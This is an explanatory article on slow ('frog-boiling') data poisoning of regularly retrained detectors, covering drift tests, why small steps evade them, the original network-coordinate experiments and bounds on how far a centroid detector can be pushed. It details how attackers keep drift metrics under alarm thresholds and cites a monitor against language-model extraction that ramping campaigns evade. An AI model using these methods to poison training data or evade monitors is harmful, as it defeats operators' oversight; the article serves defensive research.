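# Telling slow data poisoning from natural drift in detectors that are regularly retrained

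## How retraining lets new data move a detector

A detector is a statistical model that flags inputs as malicious or abnormal, such as a malware scanner, a fraud filter, a network intrusion alarm, or a turbine fault monitor. Detectors learn from examples, which become outdated as programmers adopt new libraries, customers change how they pay, and engineers replace pumps. Operators therefore retrain the model periodically on recent data, much of it collected while the detector was in use.

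Retraining keeps the detector useful, but it also gives whoever produces the data some influence over the model. An attacker who can add examples to the stream can try to steer the next version, which security researchers call poisoning. Frog-boiling, named after the tale of the frog in slowly heating water, is the slow form of this attack, in which the attacker spreads the poison over many retraining rounds in steps small enough to pass each check.

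This is harder for operators to catch because the data also changes for other reasons. *Natural drift*, also called concept drift, is a change in the data that no one made to mislead the model. *Adversarial drift* is a change that an attacker makes to the training data so that the retrained model moves where the attacker wants.

### One round of the loop

For example, a company that sells a scanner for Windows programs needs tens to hundreds of millions of files to train it, far more than its own staff could gather. It buys them from threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal, where users upload files for scanning. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that those users include attackers. The volume of files makes careful screening very hard.

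Next the company filters and labels what it bought. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, write both steps as a single function Γ, which maps each file to 0 (benign), 1 (malicious) or ⊥ (rejected or left unlabelled). If D is the old training set, I the ordinary incoming files and P the attacker's files, the new training set is

D′ = D ∪ {(x, Γ(x)) : x ∈ I ∪ P and Γ(x) ≠ ⊥}.

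The attacker enters the process at I ∪ P. Files from both sets arrive through the same feed, and Γ can use only the contents of each file.

Most labels come from the antivirus engines that the platform runs on every upload, and human analysts can label only a small fraction. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) simulates a typical arrangement for Android apps, in which the detector scores each month's new apps and an analyst labels the 400 it is least certain about. The dataset holds 224,965 apps from four years, or about 4,700 a month, so the analyst labels roughly one in twelve. This selection can help an attacker. Forty apps built to look ambiguous would be under 1% of the month's arrivals, but they would be 10% of the new labels if the detector picked them all. The *poisoned share*, written ν, is the fraction of incoming training data that the attacker controls,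 and an auditor should measure it after selection.

Then the company retrains the model, either on its whole history of labelled files or on a *training window*, a set of recent data from which the oldest files drop out as new ones come in. The company deploys the new model to customers, and the model's scores on the next batch help determine which files the analyst sees next month.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines control over training data as the ability to insert or modify samples. An outsider who uploads files can only insert them. They cannot edit or delete what the company has stored, or change its training code.

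Whether outsiders can set labels depends on how easily they can fool the source of the labels. Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control the verdicts of several independent antivirus engines, and they studied attacks in which every poisoned file carries its true label (*clean-label* poisoning). More recently, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker who changes a few bytes in a file so that the engines reverse their verdict, then submits it through the ordinary public channel. That attacker also has no access to the victim's pipeline.

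An attacker who can add training data but not change or delete what is already there has less influence on a detector that keeps its whole history, because the old clean data stays and outweighs the new. A training window removes that protection by dropping old data on schedule. With monthly retraining and a twelve-month window, all the data from before the attack is gone after one year. Any poison that gets in is also used again at every retraining until it ages out.

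### Why the operator cannot simply stop

An operator who never retrains is safe from poisoning, but the detector becomes less accurate over time. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) illustrate how large the decline can be. They collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014, and tested them on later apps without retraining. They measured performance by F1, which combines the fraction of malware caught with the fraction of alarms that are correct. A boosted decision tree model scored 97.5% on held-out months of the training years, 59.5% on average over 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% over 2018 to 2025. In that last period it missed 64% of the malware.

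The detector's performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. False alarms stayed rare throughout, so an operator who watched only for complaints would not have noticed the declines.

Decay alone doesn't prove that retraining helps, which requires comparing detectors that are retrained with ones that aren't. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by measuring recall, the fraction of malware caught, with the false-positive rate (the fraction of harmless files flagged) fixed at 1%. On Android apps, a random forest that was never updated averaged 71.9% recall, against 83.1% for one retrained every quarter on fully labelled data. On Windows files the gap was much wider, 56.6% against 86.7% with monthly retraining. The Android figures are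 a safer guide because the Windows data combines two releases that were sampled differently, and the abrupt change between them probably accounts for some of the Windows gap.

Freezing a detector for a shorter period can reduce detection only slightly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test on fourteen months of Windows malware, with training on the first three. In the last two months, the frozen model caught 96.2% of malware, compared with 99.5% with monthly retraining. Problems appeared first in other measures. A threshold meant to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, and malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. Freezing a detector for some weeks, for example to investigate a suspicious batch, may therefore be acceptable even where freezing it for years is not.

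A detector can be retrained only when a drift alarm goes off. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this policy with never retraining and with retraining on every batch. Alarm-driven retraining came close to the accuracy of retraining on every batch with far fewer new models, and never retraining was clearly worst. Retraining less often saves computation and gives an attacker fewer chances to influence the detector. However, the alarm responds to change in the data whatever the cause, so an attacker may be able to set it off deliberately or keep changes too small to trigger it.

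Letting the model label its own data saves analysts work, but Minnei and colleagues found that it did worse than no retraining at all. On the Windows files, recall fell from 56.6% to about 52% when the model labelled a tenth of each batch, and to about 48% when it labelled 80%. This happened without an attack, because the model's mistakes became training labels for the next model. An attacker who can cause a few such mistakes gets the same feedback without further effort.

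### The forms of natural drift

Write x for the features of an input and y for its label. As Han, Wang and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, set it out, drift is a change in the joint distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

and so it can come from either factor or from both. A change in P(x) alone is *virtual drift*: the mix of inputs changes, but any given input means what it meant before. Office staff start working from home, and the network carries more remote logins, all of them harmless. A change in P(y | x) is *real* or *actual drift*, in which the same input now deserves a different verdict. Suppose only system administrators used a certain remote-control tool last year, and this year ransomware gangs install it too.

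Virtual drift seems able to hurt a model's performance, although Han and colleagues hold that it does not. Their claim would be true of a model that was right on every input, but a trained model is reliable only on inputs like its training data, and virtual drift brings inputs that are different. In the Android data of Herzog and colleagues, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never occur in the training year.

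Drift also differs in pace. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) gives formulas for the usual types. Let D₀ be the old distribution, D₁ the new one, and j the position of an item in the stream.

- In *sudden* drift the data follows D₀ before some moment t and D₁ from then on, as after a forced software update.
- *Incremental* drift passes through a series of mixtures. Between a start t₁ and an end t₂, item j follows

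  pⱼ = (1 − αⱼ) D₀ + αⱼ D₁, with αⱼ = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

- In *gradual* drift the stream switches back and forth between D₀ and D₁, with D₀ turning up less and less often.
- In *recurring* drift an earlier distribution returns, as holiday spending does every December.

Incremental and gradual drift are more alike than their names suggest. Korycki and Krawczyk model gradual drift by a random draw that picks D₁ over D₀ with growing probability. If they make a new uniform draw for each item, each item has exactly the mixture distribution above. The two types differ only when whole stretches of data come from D₀ alone or D₁ alone.

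Incremental drift matters most for frog-boiling, because its steps can be as small as one likes. Count j in batches instead of items and subtract one batch's distribution from the next:

pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ = (D₁ − D₀) / (t₂ − t₁).

If the change is spread evenly over fifty batches, each batch differs from the one before by a fiftieth of the total. A large change over many batches can therefore produce the same difference between neighbouring batches as a small change over a few.

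### Poisoning, evasion and the changes a detector should learn

Evasion is the older and more familiar attack. The attacker alters an input until the model gets it wrong, without changing the model. NIST distinguishes this from poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model by manipulating its training data.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) uses the same alteration for both evasion and poisoning. To evade detection, the attacker adds the alteration to malware at the time it is scanned. In the poisoning attack, the attacker adds it to harmless programs and gets them into the training set with their correct, benign labels. A model trained on those programs can learn to associate the alteration with harmless software and later let through malware that carries it.

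When an operator regularly retrains a detector, evasion and poisoning overlap, because a sample written to evade the detector may later be used to train it. Malware developers often upload drafts to public scanners, read the verdicts and revise the code until no engine flags it, according to earlier research that *Trident* (2026) cites. Some of those drafts end up in training data. The standard response is to collect the new samples, label them and retrain, a cycle that *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes as a reactive arms race.

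That reply is right, but it describes a kind of drift that fits neither of our terms. When a malware author disguises code, the resulting drift is not natural, because the author intends to mislead a model. It is also not adversarial drift as defined above, because the author wants to get past the current model, not influence the next one. (Usage varies, so readers should check what a given writer means by "adversarial drift". *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) already finds the term in work from 2013.) The detector should learn this drift as fast as it can.

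Whether an adversary caused a change and whether the model should reject it are separate questions. An experiment by Dolejš and colleagues illustrates the difference. They made malware files with small additions borrowed from benign programs and added them to a detector's training set. When the files were wrongly labelled benign, recall dropped from 94.7% to 86.0% at a poisoned share of 2.85%. They report that performance stayed stable when the files were labelled correctly, but they give no figures for that case.

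The detector ranked files about as well as before, but its alarm threshold had moved from 0.60 to 0.79, and both recall and false positives fell. Most of the lost recall therefore seems to come from the shifted threshold. Even so, the same attacker-made files did harm under one label but apparently not under the other.

A correct label does not rule out poisoning either, since clean-label poisoning uses correctly labeled samples. Some changes should be kept out of the training set even though no adversary caused them, such as those from a broken sensor or a batch of mistyped labels.

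What the operator can observe is less than either question asks for. Suppose that in round t the honest data follows Pₜ, and that the attacker supplies a share ν from a distribution Aₜ of their own choosing. The batch then follows (1 − ν)Pₜ + νAₜ. If the previous batch was clean, the change from one to the next is

(Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) + ν(Aₜ − Pₜ).

The first term is natural drift and the second is the attacker's contribution, but only their sum is visible in the data. The poisoned batch is a mixture of the same form as incremental drift, with ν in place of α, so an attacker who raises ν a little each round produces data with exactly the form of incremental drift.

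Natural drift and poisoning can produce the same change in a feature. Suppose 10% of benign apps asked for a certain permission last month and 12% do this month. A new version of Android may encourage developers to request it. It is also possible that honest developers changed nothing and an attacker submitted 2.2% of this month's batch, all of them apps that request the permission (0.978 × 10% + 2.2% ≈ 12%). Other features might reveal the attack if the attacker was careless about them, and so might the way an attack has to keep adjusting to the deployed model.

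Ordinary drift-handling systems treat any drop in performance the same way, without trying to determine its cause. Korycki and Krawczyk point to two ways of exploiting this. False drift can make a system adapt when it should not, and it can slow the system's adaptation to a real change.

A blunt remedy is to cap how much each retraining round can change the detector. A cap below the usual size of natural drift would still let the detector become outdated, though more slowly than the frozen Android models did. Any higher cap lets an attacker shift the detector in a month with little natural drift, then do the same the next month. Filtering individual files involves the same trade-off. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter that stopped 95.6% of their most heavily altered poison files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. They do not say which clean files made up the other 15.5%. If those were mostly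 unfamiliar files, the filter removed the data that the operator was retraining the detector to learn.

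## Checking one batch at a time, and why a slow attack passes

A filter like the one Dolejš and colleagues built checks one file at a time. An operator can also check each batch as a whole before training on it, since a batch full of poison should look different from ordinary data. A *batch test* compares one incoming batch with reference data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much, but it carries no information over to the next batch.

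Tests that check one batch at a time suit one-shot poisoning, in which all the harmful data arrives together. They do much worse against a slow attack, because honest batches differ by chance and a small enough step looks like one of those differences. Comparing each batch with recent data can make the attack even harder to detect, since that data soon contains the attacker's earlier steps.

### The usual tests

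Each test measures a distance between new data and reference data, and the operator chooses how large a distance sets off the alarm.

- *Distance from the centre.* For an item with features x, the Mahalanobis distance is

  d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

  where μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature this is |x − μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations between the item and the mean.

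- *Difference of means.* If the reference and the new batch have means m₀ and m₁, standard deviations s₀ and s₁, and sizes n₀ and n₁, the test computes

  z = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the difference when nothing has changed. A common rule is to raise an alarm when z passes 3.

- *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.* Let F(x) be the fraction of items with a value of x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions at any x:

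  D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|.

- *Population stability index (PSI).* Sort the values into k groups, and let qⱼ and pⱼ be the shares of the reference and of the new batch that fall in group j. Then

  PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

- *Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).* With the same groups, and with hⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2 as the average of the two shares,

  JSD = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / hⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / hⱼ).

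  It runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap.

An operator can run these on a feature of the inputs or on the detector's own scores.

PSI is popular because it comes with a rule of thumb. A value below 0.1 is usually read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) calls PSI the most widely used measure in credit scoring.

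The rule does not adjust for the amount of data. Even if nothing has changed, chance alone makes PSI positive, and the effect grows with fewer items or more groups. With ten equal groups, a standard chi-square approximation shows that chance alone pushes PSI above about 0.22 in 1% of batches of 100 items, and above about 0.022 in 1% of batches of 1,000. An alarm set at 0.1 would go off for about a third of the small batches when nothing has changed, and in the larger ones it would miss changes several times bigger than chance can explain. A better threshold is the 99th percentile of PSI across many simulated samples of the batch's size, drawn from the reference shares. PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty on one side only, which happens easily when new software brings values that the reference data lacks.

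Very large batches cause the opposite problem, because tests can flag changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that compares two samples of 100,000 customers, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the difference. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001. Operators with that much data therefore tend to want a tolerance for small changes, and an attacker can stay within it.

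### Fifty small steps

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1, each batch holds 1,000 items, and the operator compares each batch's mean with the previous batch's. The difference between two batch means has a standard error of √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045, so an alarm set at three standard errors triggers at a difference of 0.134. Suppose also that an attacker raises the mean by 0.02 per batch.

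The table shows each test's alarm line and the value the test would return for a true shift of 0.02 without noise. Except for the PSI rule of thumb, the alarm lines allow a false alarm in about 0.27% of batches. PSI and JSD use ten equal groups, and their figures are approximate.

| Test | Value for a shift of 0.02 | Alarm line | Shift needed to reach the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.02 | 0.134 | 0.13 |
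| KS statistic | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.20 |
| PSI, line set from sampling noise | 0.0004 | 0.051 | 0.22 |
| PSI, rule of thumb | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| JSD | 0.00005 | 0.0063 | 0.22 |

Checking items individually works no better, because about 2.7 in 1,000 lie more than three standard deviations from the reference mean both before and after the shift.

Noise can still make a poisoned batch trigger an alarm. The step of 0.02 is 0.45 standard errors, so noise needs to add only 2.55 more to reach the threshold. That raises the probability of an alarm for an upward shift from 0.13% per batch to about 0.5%. Over fifty batches, the operator should expect 0.27 alarms, compared with 0.07 without an attack. The attacker has roughly a three in four chance of triggering no alarms in all fifty batches, and by then the mean has moved by 1.0, or one standard deviation.

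Larger batches help because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. With 100,000 items per batch, the alarm line drops to 0.013, and a step of 0.02 crosses it 93% of the time. The attacker can restore the earlier odds of detection by taking steps of 0.002, which spreads the same total shift over 500 batches. With batches this large, the test also picks up harmless changes like the bank's extra half per cent of men, so the operator must again choose a tolerance. Manufacturers face the same problem with Shewhart charts, which plot only the current sample. For small shifts, the standards organisation ASTM points to charts that carry past results forward.

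The example leaves out the attacker's effort. Honest items still centre on 0, so by batch 50 the attacker's items have to account for the whole shift. They could do so if they made up a quarter of the batch and centred on 4 (0.25 × 4 = 1.0), but many attackers could not supply that much data. Those items would also double the batch's standard deviation, which the example holds at 1, and a comparison with old data would reveal the change. The batch test on means puts almost no limit on the attack, but the amount of data required and the change in spread may.

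### What happens when the reference moves

In the example the reference was the previous batch. This is the shortest possible *rolling reference*, meaning comparison data that the operator replaces with newer data as time passes. Write mₜ for the mean of batch t and h for the alarm line. The test limits every difference mₜ − mₜ₋₁ to h, and after T batches those differences add up to the total movement:

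m_T − m₀ = Σₜ (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) ≤ T × h.

With h = 0.134 and fifty batches, the limit on the total shift is 6.7 standard deviations. An attacker who shifted every batch by the full h would set off the alarm about half the time because of noise, so nobody would get that far. But the limit grows with every batch, so it does not protect the model.

With a *fixed reference*, every new batch is compared with the same earlier batch, so the total movement since then is tested against the alarm line. Suppose the operator had kept the last batch from before the attack. After t batches the gap is 0.02t, which crosses 0.134 at about batch 7, when the attack has moved the mean by only 0.14. From then on, each batch is more likely than not to raise an alarm. At batch 10, when the mean has moved by 0.20, the probability is 93%.

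This result assumes no natural drift. If the honest mean wanders by 0.02 per batch in random directions, its typical distance from the reference also reaches 0.134 after about 45 batches. From then on, false alarms are frequent, and the obvious fix is to replace the reference. Some monitoring software does this by default. The standard setup for Azure Machine Learning uses recent production data as the reference, although users can choose other data.

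Retraining can turn a fixed reference into a rolling one without anyone deciding on it. The credit-scoring tests that du Pisanie and colleagues review compare today's customers with the data on which the bank built its model, so the reference stays fixed as long as the model is in use. A detector retrained monthly has a new training set every month, which includes any poison that passed earlier checks.

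A longer rolling reference is a partial remedy. If the operator compares each batch with the average of the previous k batches, a steady drift of s per batch produces a constant gap of s(k + 1)/2, because the average lags behind. With k = 12 and s = 0.02, the gap is 0.13. The larger reference is also less noisy, so the alarm line falls to 0.099, and the attack sets off the alarm on more than four batches in five. An attacker who slowed to 0.003 per batch would cut the gap to 0.02 and the alarm rate to under 1%, but would need 333 batches instead of 50 to move the mean by 1.0. The gap still stops growing after twelve batches, however long the attack lasts.

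The arrangement of the windows determines which changes can escape detection. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a comparison of windows cannot detect even with unlimited data, assuming a distance that is zero only for identical distributions. For two neighbouring windows of length l that slide along the stream, the undetectable changes are those that repeat with period l, since both windows then always contain the same mixture. With a fixed reference, an undetectable change must repeat with period l and have the same average as the reference. If the reference keeps growing to include all past data, any change after the initial stretch can be detected.

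Frog-boiling is not on any of these lists. A steady rise of s per unit of time makes the averages of two neighbouring windows differ by s × l, which is never zero. With unlimited data and no tolerance, even a rolling reference would reveal the attack, so it depends on finite samples and on the tolerance that operators add.

A change that repeats once per window can also go undetected, as Hinder and colleagues confirmed on artificial streams of 1,000 items with windows of 100. They ran each test along the whole stream and kept the smallest p-value. For a change that repeated every 100 items, that value mostly lay between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm. They also used this effect on a water network, where one-week windows masked the difference between weekdays and weekends and mainly revealed a leak. But weekly windows would also hide a weekly pattern made by an attacker.

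Even with a fixed reference, a slow change takes time to detect. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added a steadily growing error to the sensor readings of simulated robots, with no attacker involved, and compared each robot's prediction errors with a baseline from before the drift. As the drift got faster, the share of runs with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all over a narrow range of speeds. Each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the slower drifts might have triggered an alarm later. Moderate drift made the most fragile robot, a one-legged hopper, fall over before any alarm went off. Damage to a detector can likewise occur before its operators have enough evidence to notice the change.

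The alarm line can move as well as the reference. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor to detect groups of accounts that jointly query a language model to copy it, with an alarm line calculated from the scores of earlier weeks. The monitor caught 95% of campaigns that started abruptly but only 12% of those that built up during the eight weeks of calibration. On later data, the detection rate of its most robust version fell from 98% to 32% when campaigns built up in the same way. Khilar explains that if the line is the 99th percentile of past scores, poisoned weeks determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history.

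### The original frog-boiling experiments

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues named the attack in 2009 in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*. They were studying network coordinate systems, which assign each computer in a peer-to-peer network a position in an abstract space so that the distance between two computers' positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Each computer regularly asks others for their positions, measures the travel time and adjusts its own position to fit.

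A position is much simpler than a malware detector, but the two are updated in a similar way. Each computer keeps updating a small model of the network with data from strangers, and it decides what to accept based on what it accepted before.

The defence in the 2009 experiments used the Mahalanobis distance. One filter compared a peer's reported error, its change of position and the travel time with averages over the last 64 updates. Another used a longer history. If an update failed either filter, the computer ignored it and left it out of the history.

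When a victim made contact, the attacker reported the victim's own position plus a small offset. At each later contact, the attacker added the same offset again, until the reported position reached a distant target. The victim accepted each report because it was close to the last one, and every accepted report became part of the history.

Chan-Tin and colleagues ran frog-boiling on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. They measured the median relative error, where relative error is |estimated time − actual time| / actual time. Without an attack, the median stayed below 0.15. With attackers on 5% of the computers, it reached 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after fourteen. They also tried an older attack on a network with no filter, in which 11% of the computers reported random positions. The median was then between 0.20 and 0.23. Frog-boiling eventually produced more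 than twice the error with about half as many attackers, even though the network it attacked was defended.

They also found that small steps did not make the attack slow. Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues gave more detail in 2011, in a longer journal article also called *The Frog-Boiling Attack*. With 11% attackers and steps of 2 milliseconds, the victims' error took four hours to start rising. With steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds it took two. After sixteen hours the error was about 0.6 for steps of 10 milliseconds and 0.4 for steps of 50 or 100, and with steps of 250 the attack failed. Being greedy cost the attacker more than being patient. (The timings do not all agree with the two-hour figure for 5% attackers, so the hours are best read as rough.)

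These computers updated every ten seconds, so two hours is 720 updates. A detector retrained every day would take almost two years to go through as many rounds, and one retrained every month would take sixty years. How much each round moves the model also differs between systems, so two hours is a poor guide to how long an attack on a malware scanner would take. Still, the result shows that an attacker can choose a step well below the alarm threshold and do serious damage within the system's working life.

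The 2011 article added two stronger defences. In one, a Kalman filter predicted the size of each update's error, and the computer rejected updates whose error differed too much from the prediction. The filter's settings came from a trusted 8% of the network's computers, which communicated only with each other. Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked this defence in simulation by pushing two groups of computers in opposite directions. With 20% attackers, the average distance from a computer to the other group's centre grew to 2.2 times the distance to its own group's centre, and the filter flagged very few of the malicious updates.

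The median relative error did not change while the network was splitting. This probably explains why trusted settings helped so little, since the filter checked the error and the attack moved the positions without changing it. Each computer also made its predictions from its own past errors, so part of the reference kept updating. Anyone who monitors a detector's overall accuracy could miss an attack on one malware family in the same way.

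Veracity, the remaining defence, used witnesses instead of statistics. Seven other computers measured the travel time to a peer and checked it against the position the peer reported. The position passed if at least four of them found an error below 0.4. A further check compared the effect of the update on a random set of computers. With 15% attackers and steps of 15 milliseconds, the ratio between the groups reached 3 and was still rising when the experiment ended. The false reports passed every check because their errors stayed within the margin that the witnesses had to allow.

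Chan-Tin and colleagues trace all this to two requirements. The system must accept some updates from others, and the range it accepts must follow recent history because conditions change. An attacker who influences recent history can therefore widen the range little by little. A regularly retrained detector has the same two requirements, and a batch test does not remove either. In some systems, though, an outside fact can limit what data is possible, as physics does for turbine sensors.

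### Malware designed to keep drift metrics low

An attacker who knows which metrics the operator monitors can try to keep them low. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how well this works on a neural network trained on Windows files, with 2,381 features per file. The paper assumed the attacker knew everything about the network. The attack altered the features of malware, within a fixed limit per feature, to make the network classify it as benign. Some versions added a penalty for moving too far from the original malware. The paper then compared the network's scores for the altered and original malware.

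When the alterations were tiny, the metrics hardly moved. PSI was 0.0025 and the KS statistic 0.018 without a penalty on the size of the change, and 0.0008 and 0.012 with one. But only about 3% of the malware passed as benign. Even that may overstate the attack's effect, since it includes malware the network would have missed anyway, and allowing alterations ten times larger did not raise the percentage.

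Attacks with higher evasion also caused visible drift. The attack without a penalty got 72% of the malware through at an average PSI of 0.51, about twice the usual threshold of 0.25 for a substantial change. Penalizing maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the distance between two sets of data, gave the best trade-off, with 95% getting through at a PSI of 0.33. Another setting with the same penalty got 20% through at a PSI of 0.20, which would prompt an investigation by an operator who uses a threshold of 0.1 but not by one who waits for 0.25.

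These PSI values come from comparing malware in which every file was altered with malware in which none was. In a live stream, only some files would be altered. If they made up a tenth of the files in the comparison, PSI would be at most a tenth as large, so the 0.51 would fall to 0.05 or less and pass the rule of thumb. The attack also changed feature values directly, which is easier than building working programs that have those values.

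The study tests evasion, not poisoning, so its PSI figures describe a single jump from ordinary malware to altered malware. If the detector's batches are compared against a rolling reference, someone poisoning it could spread the same change over as many batches as needed to keep the metrics from flagging it.

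## Working out how far an attacker can push the model

Batch tests barely limit a patient attacker, but the attacker still has to supply the data. For one simple detector, researchers have proved how far a given amount of data can move the model. That distance depends much more on the attacker's share of the data than on their patience.

*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits Nelson with the first analysis of how far an attacker can push the model, in 2005, and Nelson and Joseph with another in 2006. That early work dealt with a detector that never discards its training data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended it to detectors with a training window and to attackers who control only part of the data.

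### The detector and the best attack on it

The detector has a centre c, which is the mean of its training points, and a radius r. It flags an input x if x lies further than r from the centre (‖x − c‖ > r). Engineers have used detectors like this for network intrusions, wireless sensors and vibrations in jet engines.

If a new point lies within the radius, the detector treats it as normal and immediately trains on it. Otherwise it raises an alarm and discards the point. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and because a radius that adjusted itself would give the attacker something else to poison.

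The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that it now rejects, such as a web request that takes over a server. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centre, and can add points but not change old ones. Few real attackers know that much, but a limit that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones.

Let a be the direction from the original centre c₀ to A, written as a vector of length 1. The displacement after i new points is

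Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r.

The displacement counts only the centre's movement towards the target, A, and is measured in radii, so a displacement of 0.1 is a tenth of a radius. The attack succeeds when the displacement equals the original gap between A and the edge of the accepted region.

Any point that the detector accepts has the form x = c + b, where b is no longer than r. It moves the centre in proportion to b, so its push towards the target is proportional to b · a. That product is largest when b points straight at the target and has length r. The best point is therefore

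x = c + r a,

which lies on the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. A point further out would go to waste, and one closer in would push less. After each update the edge has moved a little, so the attacker can place the next point a little further out. This is frog-boiling in its simplest form.

### If the attacker supplies all the new data

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and every later point comes from the attacker. If the detector keeps everything, the k-th new point has a weight of 1/(n + k) in the mean, and so it adds that much displacement. The total after i points is

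Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points to achieve a displacement of D. This number grows exponentially with D because each new point has less weight than the one before.

A training window of fixed size n removes this protection. Kloft and Laskov proved their exact result for a simplified window, called *average-out*, which makes room for each new point by removing a copy of the current mean. Every new point then has a weight of 1/n, however long the attack has lasted, and

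Dᵢ = i/n.

Removing a random old point gives the same result on average. Removing the old point most similar to the new one keeps the data varied, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations displacement still grew linearly, and faster in data with more dimensions.

Real training windows usually drop the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as similar to average-out, and displacement does grow linearly in the long run, but the same reasoning gives the attacker a higher speed. While the attacker is replacing the original data, each update removes a clean point, which lies on average at displacement 0, and adds one at displacement D + 1:

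Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ + (Dᵢ + 1)/n.

After n points the centre has moved (1 + 1/n)ⁿ − 1 radii, or about 1.72 instead of 1. Later the window drops the attacker's own early points, and the speed settles at about 2/n radii per point. This is because the centre is the average of the window, so it trails the newest point by about half a window. The newest point is always one radius ahead, so the centre advances one radius every n/2 points.

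The table gives the number of points the attacker needs when n is 1,000.

| Displacement (radii) | Unlimited memory | Average-out window | Window that drops the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs many more poisoning points to reach a distant target but hardly any more to reach a close one. The real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested, described below, all needed a push of less than 0.18 radii, so keeping all the data would have made the attacker add only a few dozen extra points.

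Unlimited memory also stops the detector from following natural drift, because legitimate new points lose weight along with poisoned ones. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) bounds the error of learning from the latest w samples. The two main terms in the bound are a sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√w, and a drift error, which is the largest change in the data within the window. The paper's algorithm picks a nearly optimal window length without being given the drift rate. The paper doesn't model an attacker, and poisoning adds an error that changing the window length may not remove.

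### If the attacker supplies only a share

Most detectors also receive harmless data during an attack. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, the poisoned share, and otherwise from a harmless source whose mean stays at c₀. Suppose also, for now, that the detector accepts every harmless point.

With an average-out window, each poisoned point pushes the centre forward by 1/n. Each harmless point pulls it back by D/n on average, because the harmless data still centres on c₀. The expected change per point is

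E(Dᵢ₊₁) − E(Dᵢ) = [ν − (1 − ν) E(Dᵢ)] / n.

The push is constant, while the pull grows as the centre moves away. They balance when the displacement is ν/(1 − ν). Starting from 0, the expected displacement after i points, poisoned and harmless together, is

E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] · ν/(1 − ν).

The factor in square brackets is always below 1, so the average displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for a poisoned share of 5%, 0.11 for 10%, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%. With a share of 5% and a window of 1,000, the average displacement is 0.032 radii after 1,000 points and 0.050 after 3,000.

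A longer window delays the attacker but does not change the limit. It also makes the centre steadier, which matters because the limit applies to the average and individual runs vary around it. For a 5% share and a window of 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, almost half the limit. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024 radii. An attacker who needs the detector to accept A only once could wait for a favourable fluctuation, so a target slightly beyond the limit is not safe when the window is short.

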